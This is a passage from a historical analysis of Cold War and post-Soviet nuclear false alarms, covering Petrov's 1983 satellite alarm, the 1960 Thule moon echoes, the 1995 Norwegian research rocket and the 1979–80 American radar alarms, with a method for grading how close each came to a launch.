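Its writers call this reconstruction a "guess", and they cite no weather records for Montana that day. The general idea that sunlight caused the alarm has wider support. An interview with Petrov, printed in 2004 in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reports that Soviet engineers traced the alarm to sunlight on clouds over the Montana silos. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list on the GlobalSecurity website, gives the same cause. Podvig's 2002 history attributes the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections from the sun, but it cites later work by Forden for this, so it is not independent confirmation. None of these accounts cites the Soviet investigators' own report.

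The alignment also cannot have been as exact as Forden and colleagues describe. They write that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have continued to the sun. But just after midnight in Moscow, it is early afternoon in Montana, where the late-September sun is roughly 40 degrees above the horizon. A level cloud acting as a mirror would have reflected the light upward at the same angle, far above the satellite, which was only about 12 degrees above the horizon. Tilted ice crystals or ordinary scattering could still have sent a good deal of light towards the satellite. Reflected sunlight remains the likely cause, but the mirror explanation probably oversimplifies the geometry.

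### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov sat on a mezzanine above a control room the size of a gymnasium, in charge of about 80 technicians and 40 officers. When the siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch", many of them jumped to their feet and looked up at him. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work.

A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The computer identified the missiles as Minuteman IIs and gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. A case study by Chatham House, a British research institute, describes the rating as a figure "3" on the console.

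A signal had to pass a long series of computer checks to earn that rating. Petrov told the BBC that there were 28 or 29, while the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* says there were more than 30. The checks seem to have examined the same satellite data in different ways, so passing all of them was much weaker evidence than 30 separate observations would have been. Sunlight on a cloud could pass every check if it looked enough like a rocket plume.

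Petrov had few other sources to check the warning against. According to Chatham House, the readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that sunlight caused the alarm, because a reflection bright enough to fool one satellite should look different from another orbit. The other readings may have been less independent than they sounded, or the report that they matched may be wrong.

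He could also ask the people who watched the satellites' pictures. Each satellite carried several smaller telescopes that gave a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light, and Podvig reports that operators used these as a second channel. Petrov told the BBC that a group of operators had registered no missiles, but Chatham House writes that poor weather had made a visual check impossible. The absence of a rocket plume would have been real evidence against a launch only if the view was clear.

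Petrov then telephoned headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called after two minutes. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint of the earlier article, adds details from his interview with David Hoffman of The Washington Post, in which he said he was in shock for 15 seconds and decided in less than five minutes.

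### Petrov's reasons

Accounts of the night often give three reasons, some better than others, why Petrov judged the alarm false. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, lists all three: the warning showed only five missiles, he did not entirely trust the new system, and the ground radars were not confirming the launches.

Petrov expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and this reasoning is sound, though limited. Destroying the Soviet missile force on the ground would have required hitting more than a thousand silos at about the same time. Each Minuteman II carried one warhead, so five missiles would have achieved little except to guarantee retaliation.

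The argument could still have misled him in a real attack. By the time he decided, the computer had reported five missiles, up from one a few minutes earlier, and a large attack also begins with a few launches. Oko could not detect missiles from submarines, so five ICBMs might have been only the detectable part of a larger attack. American war plans had included limited nuclear strikes since the mid-1970s. An accidental or unauthorised launch might also have involved only a few missiles.

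Soviet commanders were worried about a smaller attack, one that would not need hundreds of missiles. General Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, described this fear in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, and Yesin's colleagues believed these could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes and kill the leadership before it could order a response.

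The small number of warheads was therefore a better reason for waiting than for believing the alarm was false. Five could have killed an enormous number of people, but they could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Its leaders could have waited for radar confirmation and still had most of their missiles.

Petrov also had good reason to distrust Oko. Only seven of its first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a self-destruct charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Votintsev, the general who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces, described both failing spacecraft and software problems in his memoirs. The Union of Concerned Scientists has pointed out that false alarms are more common early in the life of a warning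 system, and Oko had been on full duty for only about a year.

But many of Oko's known failures could not explain this alarm, because a dead satellite causes missed detections rather than false reports of missiles. The software problems were more relevant, and Petrov knew them first-hand because he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, according to Chatham House. Software and testing errors had also caused false alarms in other parts of the Soviet warning network. In July 1978, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a radar near Irkutsk detected a Chinese missile test, and the computer reported an attack for 25 seconds because programmers had simplified the shape of the Soviet border to save memory. In March 1979, a crew testing a reserve computer switched it to live operation while it was still simulating an American missile.

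Even this kind of distrust doesn't help an officer tell a false alarm from a real one. Oko would have been just as new during a real attack, and the warning would have come through the same computer, so an officer who relied on this reason alone would have to dismiss every alarm.

The missing radar confirmation is the weakest of the three reasons, because Petrov made his decision before the ground radars could have detected any missiles. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could detect an ICBM for at most the last 15 minutes or so of its half-hour flight, and Petrov decided in less than five minutes. In The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), an interview by the Associated Press, he explained that he considered the radars more reliable than the satellites. He may well have been right, but for roughly the first 15 minutes the radar screens would have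 been empty whether or not an attack was under way.

The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to reach American territory and were supposed to detect launches almost immediately. Podvig found that they never worked well enough to play a significant role in early warning.

Radar became useful only after Petrov had made his decision, as the minutes passed and nothing appeared. He told the Sun Journal that he waited a terrifying 15 minutes, but told the BBC that it took 23 minutes to realize nothing had happened.

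Petrov also told the BBC that the alarm was suspiciously strong. This reason gets less attention than the other three and may be better than any of them. He was not sure that a signal could have passed all those checks under the conditions that night, and Chatham House quotes a later judgment that the system "technically could not give the highest degree of reliability" in such conditions. The NORAD officers reasoned similarly in June 1980, when they noticed that their displays did not behave as they would in an attack. This reasoning requires someone who knows the machine well, and it could fail badly, since a real launch in clear view would presumably have earned the highest rating too.

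Petrov was still not certain. In more than one interview he put the odds of an attack at 50-50, and he told the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. Yet he reported a false alarm in a firm voice. If he really thought the chance was even, he gave his superiors a much more confident judgment than his own.

### What Petrov's post required

Accounts differ on whether judging the alarm was part of Petrov's job. Forden and colleagues write that his centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them to the main warning centre. Petrov told the BBC that the decision was his, but that the rules required him to base it on the computer's output. He also told the Sun Journal that he had written the emergency protocol himself.

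PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from a Russian research organisation, is much more sceptical. It says that the duty officer had to pass on every alarm, and that analysing it was the job of the main warning centre, which could compare it with other sensors. The article also criticises Petrov for changing his story between interviews. Sometimes he said that the rules forbade him to use the picture operators' reports, and sometimes that their failure to confirm the launch had helped him decide. These two accounts hardly contradict each other, since someone can easily be influenced by evidence that the rules tell him to ignore.

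The accounts of his duties may also differ less than they seem to. In nearly all of them, Petrov telephoned his superiors. In the BBC's article, he decides not to report the missiles but then calls to report a malfunction. He told headquarters about the alarm and said it was false, though the rules may not have allowed him to add that judgment.

Headquarters may already have known about the alarm. According to Hoffman's interview, an alert had gone automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues are more cautious. They consider this possible because Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was phoning him for information. Podvig's later reconstruction of the warning chain also allows for alarms being passed up automatically. However, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* describes the incident as the failure of one subsystem, which did not send a false warning to the command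 posts that the full system was meant to notify.

These claims could be about two different messages. Officers at higher levels may have seen the satellite alarm on their own screens, while the main warning centre never issued the formal warning of a missile attack. This is an inference, but it fits most of the evidence. If it is right, Petrov could not have stopped the alarm by staying silent, and his call mattered because it gave the officers above him a reason to disregard it.

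Petrov could not have launched anything, since three levels of command stood between his centre and the political leadership. Yesin said the decision to launch belonged to the general secretary, then Yuri Andropov, and recalled that the leadership needed at least three or four minutes to make it in exercises. Some newspapers nevertheless called Petrov the man at the red button. Petrov once told an interviewer that his post had a button under a sealed metal cap, but that nobody had connected any wires to it. General Vasily Lata, a retired officer whom PIR Center consulted, denies that there was ever a button.

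Lata's and Votintsev's accounts also differ on how far the leadership relied on Oko. Lata says the system was still in trial operation and did not yet feed into decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. Podvig, relying on Votintsev's memoirs, writes that the military formally accepted Oko and put it on combat duty in 1982. Votintsev was better placed to know the formal date. But the military had also accepted Oko for limited duty in 1978, when it never had more than two working satellites, so formal acceptance did not mean that the system worked well. If the leaders knew this, they had more reason to wait for the radars. Another retired general, Vladimir Dvorkin, told the Associated Press that they would have waited.

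### The reprimand

Petrov received no award. A few days later he got an official reprimand for not filling in his logbook during the alarm, when he had the intercom in one hand and the telephone in the other.

Votintsev, who made the incident public in the early 1990s, gave a more favourable account, saying that Petrov's correct actions had been "duly noted". The Associated Press reported that Petrov's commanding officer did not support him at the time. Votintsev may have praised Petrov at first and become less generous once the investigation began.

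Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to blame human error rather than admit that the system had gone into service too early. He also thought that decorating him would have required punishing someone else, perhaps one of the prominent scientists who had designed Oko. There is some support for this in the Sun Journal, which reported that a military panel found many other defects in the system and blamed assembly workers in Moldova, after which the work moved to Ukraine. Votintsev's reputation does not seem to have suffered. *Зона ответственности* (Поздеев, 2019), a Russian book for the general's centenary, records that he became a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of the highest Soviet honours, in February 1984.

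PIR Center's claim that the army discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident without permission is doubtful. By PIR Center's own account, nobody mentioned the alarm in public until Votintsev did so in 1993, nine years after Petrov had left the military. Petrov told the Sun Journal that he missed further promotion but that nobody persecuted him, and that he went on working shifts at the centre. In 1984 he left the military for a technical organisation that worked on the satellites, and in 1993 he retired to look after his sick wife.

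### A second viewing angle

On 29 March 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched an Oko satellite called Cosmos 1546 into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. By May it was in position over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west. From there it could watch the American missile fields all day, at the same grazing angle as the other satellites but from a different direction.

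Comparing the views from two satellites gave the operators a way to check whether a signal was reflected sunlight. A rocket plume gives off its own heat in every direction, so satellites in different places should both detect it, while a reflection is bright only from certain directions. Forden and colleagues argue that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. Podvig is a little less confident, noting that sunlight could also blind the geostationary satellite. The two satellites were unlikely to be affected by sunlight at the same moment, but both detected infrared light, so comparing them was a weaker check than radar.

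Forden and colleagues treat the new satellite as a sign that their explanation of the alarm is right, but the timing makes this less convincing. Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union registered the position at 24 degrees west with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and said it would start using it in 1982. The military therefore had plans for a satellite there before the alarm, though the alarm may have made the launch more urgent. It also wanted one because a single geostationary satellite could keep some watch on the missile fields even if all the others failed.

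Engineers also changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections, according to Forden and colleagues. These changes were probably a more direct response to the alarm, though few details are public.

Russia lost this second view between March 1999 and August 2001, when it had no working geostationary warning satellite. For much of that time, at most one satellite at a time could have detected an American launch. RAND later based a hypothetical crisis on the same weakness. In its scenario, a lone Russian satellite detects flares near the American missile fields, but its data do not immediately show whether they are launches, fires at oil and gas facilities, or sunlight on high clouds.

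Radar would have been a better check, but the sun could disturb radar too. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* records that in April 1980 a burst of radio noise from the sun set off a warning at a radar near Riga. On 25 December 1982 solar noise affected radars at Sevastopol and Balkhash, more than 3,000 kilometres apart, and again caused the system to issue a warning. Such interference looks different from a track of incoming missiles. Still, simultaneous disturbances at two distant radars would have been poor evidence of an attack, because the same solar noise could affect both.

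### The moon over Greenland

A similar false alarm occurred on 5 October 1960, when echoes from the moon set off the American radar at Thule, Greenland. That radar was also new, and its computer reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the radar showed dozens of missiles and that NORAD went to its highest level of alert before officials traced the echoes to the moon rising over Norway.

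A radar can mistake the moon, which is about 384,000 kilometres away, for missiles a few thousand kilometres away. It works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo takes less than three hundredths of a second to return from a missile 4,000 kilometres away, and about 2.6 seconds from the moon. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the computer matches the late echo to a recent pulse, it will place the object far too close.

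NORAD, like Petrov, had a warning from a single new sensor with a very high confidence rating. In both cases the rating probably measured how well the signal fitted the computer's description of a missile, and neither description ruled out the natural object that the sensor had detected. NORAD had one piece of evidence that Petrov lacked, which was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting and so was unlikely to order an attack on the United States that day.

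The moon was also the easier problem to fix. Astronomers can predict its position years ahead, so engineers can program a radar to ignore echoes from that direction and distance. Engineers could not predict the clouds over Montana that way, and a filter that removed every bright flash near the missile fields might also have removed a real launch.

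## Identifying a real object in flight: the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators reported an unidentified ballistic missile rising from northern Norway. Their radars were working and had detected a real rocket, which scientists had fired from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights.

The checks that exposed NORAD's false alarms would not have exposed this one, because the computers and sensors were working correctly. A second type of sensor would only have confirmed the launch, since a research rocket gives off heat and reflects radio waves just as a missile does. In *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, an article for the British newspaper The Independent, Higgins reported that General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, boasted afterwards that three separate stations had tracked the rocket. Their agreement was excellent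 evidence that a rocket was flying, but it did not show that anyone was attacking Russia. Extra sensors can make such an alarm harder to dismiss, because an officer who learns that three stations have tracked the same rocket may trust the whole report more, including any claim about the rocket's purpose, which radar cannot observe.

### The flight

The rocket was a Canadian-built Black Brant XII, about 21 metres long and weighing six tonnes. Its four stages burned and dropped away one after another. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, it was meant to carry seven instruments through a "fountain" of charged particles that streams from the upper atmosphere into space.

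The rocket took off at 9:24 a.m. Moscow time. The last stage burned out after 93 seconds, leaving the payload climbing almost straight up. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, put its peak altitude at 1,453 kilometres, which is about as high as an ICBM goes. It flew north over the Svalbard archipelago and came down at 9:48, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995). Norwegian officials told the newspaper that it never came within 185 miles (about 300 kilometres) of the Russian border.

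Press reports put the landing at or near Spitsbergen, Svalbard's main island, while NASA puts it on the polar ice cap. NASA is probably right, because the Norwegians reported that the rocket landed about 1,560 kilometres from the launch site, which would take a rocket flying north well past Svalbard's northernmost island.

### Why it looked like a missile

Much of what outsiders know about the Russian side comes from a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, which Senator Pat Roberts put into the Congressional Record (Roberts, 1998, *NATO Expansion*). Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, and the Black Brant XII was bigger than any of them. Several experts told Hoffman that it resembled a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines.

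The Norwegian rocket resembled a Trident II missile more in how it moved than in size. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) calls the two roughly the same size, but a Trident II weighs about 59 tonnes, nearly ten times as much as the Norwegian rocket. General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, said that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight. Radar measures an object's position and speed but cannot detect what is inside the nose cone.

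Sokolov added that on a flatter path the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, well within that range.

Some retellings add that the rocket broke into pieces like a Trident missile releasing its warheads. Frontline's *A Close Call*, a page from an American television documentary, describes the pieces as apparently heading for Moscow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says that one of President Yeltsin's commanders mistook the falling stages for warheads. Radar operators could well have seen a stage separate. The direction is harder to believe, since the rocket was flying north and Moscow lies to the south-east. The Center also wrongly states that the Russian news did not report the incident for a week; a Russian agency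 reported it the same day.

The rocket's location also made it look like a possible attack. American submarines were known to patrol the Norwegian Sea, and Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told the Los Angeles Times that a missile from there could hit Moscow in under 15 minutes. Nikolai Devyanin, who designed the Cheget, the Russian "nuclear briefcase", thought this rocket could have reached the Kola Peninsula, where Russia kept nuclear-armed submarines, in five or six minutes.

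Devyanin told Hoffman that the operators could expect a reprimand for a false, panicky report, but that they also remembered Mathias Rust, a German teenager who in 1987 flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed it in Red Square, disgracing the military. They decided to report an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

That report was accurate. The operators in 1995 passed on their uncertainty, whereas Petrov had given his superiors a firm verdict on an alarm that he privately thought had a 50-50 chance of being real. But the operators' superiors knew no more than they did. According to Hoffman, the general on duty also preferred to send the report upwards rather than take the blame for a disaster.

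### The attack that begins with one missile

Petrov had dismissed five missiles as too few for a first strike, but military planners had thought of one attack that could begin with a single missile. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere strips electrons from the air below it. The disturbed air absorbs and bends radio waves, so radars may fail to detect objects behind it. The explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics over a huge area. One warhead could therefore blind the radars or cripple communications just before a much larger attack arrived.

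It is uncertain whether anyone in Russia thought of a blinding attack during the flight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* reports that the rocket's path suggested such an attack. The Western officials cited by Hoffman said more cautiously that fear of a pulse might have been one factor. Krasnaya Zvezda, the Russian military's newspaper, described the blinding attack in a 2014 article quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). Sokolov spoke much sooner after the event. In the remarks that survive in English, he mentioned only that nobody had told his officers what the missile was or where it was going.

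Russia's satellites could help only a little. Chatham House names two that were monitoring that morning and working correctly. They covered the American missile fields but not submarines at sea, so the lack of a satellite warning was good evidence only that no ICBMs were on the way.

### Where the rocket was going

The operators could at least work out where the object would land. A ballistic missile can change course only while its motors burn. After that, gravity determines its path, as with a thrown ball, so a computer can calculate the landing point from its position and velocity. While a motor is still burning, the computer can only estimate the area the missile might reach.

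The radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, was about 730 kilometres from Andøya. The curve of the Earth would have hidden the rocket from the radar for at least the first 40 kilometres of its climb, so the operators probably saw only the last part of its powered flight. Once the powered flight ended, the rocket's path was fixed, but the operators could not be sure that no further stage would fire.

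A rough calculation suggests that a working radar should soon have shown which way the rocket was heading. To land 1,560 kilometres to the north after 24 minutes, the payload had to travel north at an average of about 1.1 kilometres a second. To land on the Kola Peninsula, it would have needed hardly any northward speed and an eastward speed of about half a kilometre a second.

Russian accounts mostly agree that the operators quickly recognised that the rocket was not a threat. A source in the air defence command told the news agency Interfax that afternoon that the trajectory had shown the missile would land outside Russia. Officers at a warning station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that it was heading for Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary action. In Frontline's much tenser account, commanders waited four minutes for an order to launch, and the objects fell into the sea eight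 minutes after the alarm. That timing can be right only if the alarm came 16 minutes into the flight, when the payload was already descending.

Knowing the landing point would not have ruled out a blinding attack, because a warhead meant to explode in space does not have to land anywhere. The Russian journalist Mikhail Rodkin wrote in 2018 that the military reassured Yeltsin that the missile was not approaching Russia and so could not blind the radars. But an explosion over the Norwegian Sea could still disturb the air through which the radars watched for Tridents. The passage of time probably gave better reassurance, as the rocket passed its highest point about 12 minutes after launch without exploding and no other missiles appeared.

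### The notice from Norway

Tracking can show that a rocket will miss, but identifying it as a research rocket requires advance notice. The Norwegian Foreign Ministry had given that notice to every embassy in Oslo in a diplomatic note dated 21 December 1994. A Norwegian military spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the date was 14 December, but the note itself is better evidence.

The ministry announced that one Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets would be launched from Andøya between 15 January and 10 February. Each could go up on any day in that period, between five in the morning and noon, depending on scientific conditions. The ministry listed the areas where each stage would fall, mainly as a warning to ships, and asked the embassies to pass the information to their governments. It told the embassies that they need not reply, so it had no way of knowing whether the information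 had arrived.

Even for a reader who had it, the note was an imperfect way to identify the rocket. It gave a launch period covering 27 mornings and omitted the rocket's height, its speed and the fact that it was larger than the earlier ones. An officer could have inferred the larger size from the predicted impact of the last stage, at more than 85 degrees north, but only with some thought.

Norway also gave more exact notices. Higgins reported that Norway had posted a warning on the international air traffic control network and, on the day of the launch, announced the time and place on the radio frequencies used by ships. A Russian scientist was at the range that morning. None of this was secret, but a radar crew with only a few minutes does not have time to search shipping announcements.

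Accounts differ on how far the note got. Roberts told the Senate that it "got lost in the mail", but according to the article he was introducing, it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Chatham House cites a claim that an error at the Russian Foreign Ministry kept it from the General Staff and the rest of the military. The Jamestown Foundation writes that it apparently never reached the missile force's command centre. Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, most likely did not receive it.

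The idea that the notice was lost in the mail is the easiest to reject, because Russian officials soon confirmed to reporters that Norway had given notice. Some Russian office therefore had the note, and it probably stopped somewhere between the Foreign Ministry and the radar crews, though no public investigation has established where. It is also possible that the military received it and filed it with the hundreds of earlier ones, so the crews expected a small rocket and did not recognise a large one. Hoffman reports that notices of earlier launches had reached them. The routine may have made this one easy to overlook.

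### Did Yeltsin use the Cheget?

At 4:15 that afternoon, more than six hours after the rocket had landed, a military source told Interfax that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile. The report briefly pushed up the dollar. It was false, since Russia had no defences in the region that could have intercepted a missile, and Interfax withdrew it within about an hour. The next day, on a visit to Lipetsk, Yeltsin announced that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time.

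If this is true, it is the only known case of a leader activating such a terminal because of a warning. The table compares the main accounts, most of which come from Hoffman's article or the collection published by Russia Matters.

| Person | Account | Knowledge and possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Yeltsin | He contacted the defence minister and generals at once, and they followed the rocket "from beginning to end" | He would have known, but he was under heavy criticism for the war in Chechnya |
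| Nikolai Devyanin | The alert set off the cases of Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | He designed the Cheget, so he knew the system and had some reason to favour a story in which it worked |
| Nikolai Sokov, former diplomat | The system activated itself all the way up to Yeltsin's case, then returned to normal within minutes | He had left the Russian Foreign Ministry in 1992 |
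| Peter Pry, former CIA officer | A leader opened a nuclear briefcase in earnest for the first time | He wrote a book on the incident that quotes Yeltsin and Devyanin |
| Pavel Podvig | The alarm probably went no higher than the command centre of the early-warning army | He has talked to people who knew how the system worked, but no official documents are open |

Devyanin gave the most detailed description. The duty general received the radar report on a terminal called Krokus and passed it to Kavkaz, the communications network that connects the leadership. Kavkaz then sent an alert to the three cases. Yeltsin spoke to the other two holders by telephone while they all watched the rocket's track. This is a believable account of how the system was supposed to work, but it is less clear how Devyanin knew that it had worked that way that morning.

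Pry called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". That judgment depends on the case having been opened while leaders still feared an attack. Pry used Yeltsin and Devyanin as sources, so his book adds little independent support for either account. The Russian expert interviewed in Frontline's *Alexander Pikayev*, who surveyed the early-warning system in 1997, also believed that Yeltsin had used the case, but he saw the episode as proof that the system was efficient.

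Many Russians took the announcement as bravado, meant to distract attention from Chechnya, where the army was doing badly. The newspaper Kommersant suggested as much two days after the launch. Some Western military observers in Moscow suspected that Yeltsin had invented the story. His remarks in Lipetsk gave them some grounds for suspicion. He complained that the media kept calling the army weak, and said the army had now proved itself. "Maybe someone decided to test us a bit," he added. Kolesnikov made a similar point about foreign observers who had dismissed the army after Chechnya.

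The warning forces had their own reason to emphasise the incident. Izvestia reported in 1997 that a proposal had been made to put missile defence under the Strategic Missile Forces, and that the rocket gave missile defence officers a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were.

These motives are weaker evidence than they seem, because a president who really had used the case would have been just as glad to say so. Yeltsin's other boast casts more doubt on his story. He said the military knew "immediately", in less than a minute, where the rocket had come from and where it would land. If so, it is hard to see why anyone needed to activate the nuclear command system.

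Podvig has become more sceptical that the alarm reached Yeltsin. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), he wrote that it seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. By 2020 he thought it highly unlikely that it had reached Yeltsin. In his 2025 paper he writes that no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. He also cites a private message from Blair in 2014 as some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the next day, which would explain why Yeltsin described using it. But Blair's source is not public, and in 1998 Blair had told Hoffman that the Russian strategic forces received a signal to increase their readiness.

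The alarm probably did reach a command centre in Moscow, and Yeltsin probably did not use the Cheget while the rocket was in the air. The second conclusion is less certain because it relies heavily on what unnamed people told Podvig. Even if Yeltsin did open the Cheget, he and the other holders could at most have sent the preliminary command that must precede a launch order, and there is no account of them doing so.

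Accounts also differ on how far the alert spread through the nuclear forces. Frontline describes urgent orders to submarine commanders, while Sokov heard that the alert never reached the launch crews at missile bases. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, short of a full strategic one. He called it "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Woolsey had no obvious reason to play down the danger, and his phrase better fits a force trying to find out what was happening than one waiting to launch.

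### The object off Oregon, October 1979

American officers had faced the same problem twice within six months, around the time of the NORAD computer alarms. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. This was the alarm that woke Odom at four in the morning.

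The duty officer at the NMCC should technically have escalated to a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Odom reported that the officer decided against it because neither of the other two west coast radars had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Another reason for doubt, which Odom did not mention, was that a nuclear strike on an empty stretch of the Pacific would achieve little.

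Hart and Goldwater attributed the report to a rocket body in a low orbit that air drag was about to bring down. If they were right, the radar had detected a real object and misidentified it. In a similar case a few weeks earlier, another American radar, PARCS, had reported a high-confidence track of an object that turned out to be falling from orbit.

Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told Brzezinski two days after the alarm that its cause was still undetermined. Investigators had found no sign of a malfunction, and further work had made a decaying Soviet object look less probable as the cause. Odom added that the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Speed is a good basis for doing so, because an object in low orbit moves at nearly eight kilometres a second, faster than a submarine missile of that time. He thought the cause might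 never be known.

The senators wrote a year later and may have seen the results of a longer investigation, but they gave the cause in a single line and did not explain what had resolved the earlier doubts. A falling rocket body is still the most likely explanation, partly because the radar, an old model the Air Force was about to replace, may not have measured speed well enough to rule out a missile.

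The duty officer's best reason for waiting was the lack of a second radar track, but this depended on luck. If another radar had picked up the same rocket body, it would have confirmed the track and removed that reason.

### The launch from the Kurils, March 1980

In the second American case, the officers knew they were seeing Soviet missile launches. The Soviet Union often fired missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, as it did on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time. But one missile's "threat fan", the area where the computer calculated it might land, alarmed NORAD. The fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

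NORAD and the NMCC convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. and ended it five minutes later, when tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Union's Pacific coast. Odom wrote of two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater later counted four. Odom may have been describing only those the conference discussed.

The senators identified the missiles as SS-N-6s, which had a maximum range of about 3,000 kilometres. Oregon is nearly 6,000 kilometres from the Kurils, so either the computer had not yet identified the type of missile or it had miscalculated the fan. Odom's mention of "anomalies" in the displays is consistent with both explanations. Officers who knew the type of missile could have ruled out Oregon at once, but not the nearer parts of Alaska.

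SAC changed its readiness at 9:30, two minutes before the conference began, and the president's emergency command aircraft started to roll as the call opened. Odom listened to the discussion and thought the duty officers might have been able to avoid the conference. He still considered it prudent to call one, because for those few minutes a real missile was in flight and the computer's estimate of where it might land included American territory.

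## Judging how close the alarms came to a nuclear launch

None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch, but people who have studied them disagree about how close they came to causing one. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. Seven months later, GAO auditors wrote that NORAD's false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

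Some of the disagreement is about what "close" means. An alarm can terrify the people on duty even when several more decisions would have to be made before a launch. Officers who calmly dismiss an alarm in a quiet month might also have handled the same alarm much worse during a crisis.

### A way to grade a near miss

One way to judge how close an alarm came to a launch is to count the steps that remained when it ended. The November 1979 alarm got as far as a threat assessment conference. Before a launch, officers would still have had to bring the president into a missile attack conference, the president would have had to order the launch, and the missile crews would have had to carry it out.

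The number of steps between a false alarm and a launch means little unless the steps are independent. Suppose three officers must each accept an alarm before a launch, and each wrongly accepts one false alarm in ten. If they judge from separate evidence, all three will accept about one false alarm in a thousand. But if they are watching the same display, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others, and all three will accept close to one in ten.

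The grade should also reflect what might have happened if the same fault had occurred in a more dangerous week. Otherwise it will depend heavily on the fault's timing. This method is easy to abuse, because any alarm can end in war if the grader imagines enough bad luck. It seems fair to change only one or two conditions at a time, and to introduce only conditions that really occurred in those decades, such as a political crisis, a Soviet missile test or a failed satellite.

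| Alarm | How far it went | Steps still missing | Independence of the checks | In a worse week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Threat assessment conference | Attack conference with the president; launch order; crews obey | Strong at first, with direct feeds from satellites and radars; little new evidence later | A Soviet missile test could have given the sensors real missiles to report |
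| 3 June 1980 | Threat assessment conference, after officers had rejected the data | The same three | As in 1979, and the displays also contradicted each other | SAC might have sent its bombers into the air |
| 26 September 1983 | Probably the General Staff, followed by Petrov's verdict | General Staff accepts the alarm; leaders send the preliminary command; explosions on Soviet soil; launch order; crews obey | Weak until radar could see the missiles; strong at the end | Leaders might have sent the preliminary command |
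| 25 January 1995 | Probably the early-warning army's command centre | The same five, after the command posts in between | More radars would only have confirmed the rocket; its path and the absence of explosions were better evidence | In a crisis, leaders might have feared a blinding attack |

American officers could check a computer warning against the sensors within a minute, but if they had accepted it, the president would have had to decide whether to launch with little new evidence. Soviet officers at first had almost nothing to check a satellite alarm against, but their main plan was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, and a software error cannot produce those.

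The June 1980 alarm seems less dangerous than the November 1979 one, although both led to the same level of conference, because in June the officers had already rejected the data when they convened the conference. The level of conference is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own. The number of such conferences is also uncertain, since GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June that Hart and Goldwater leave out.

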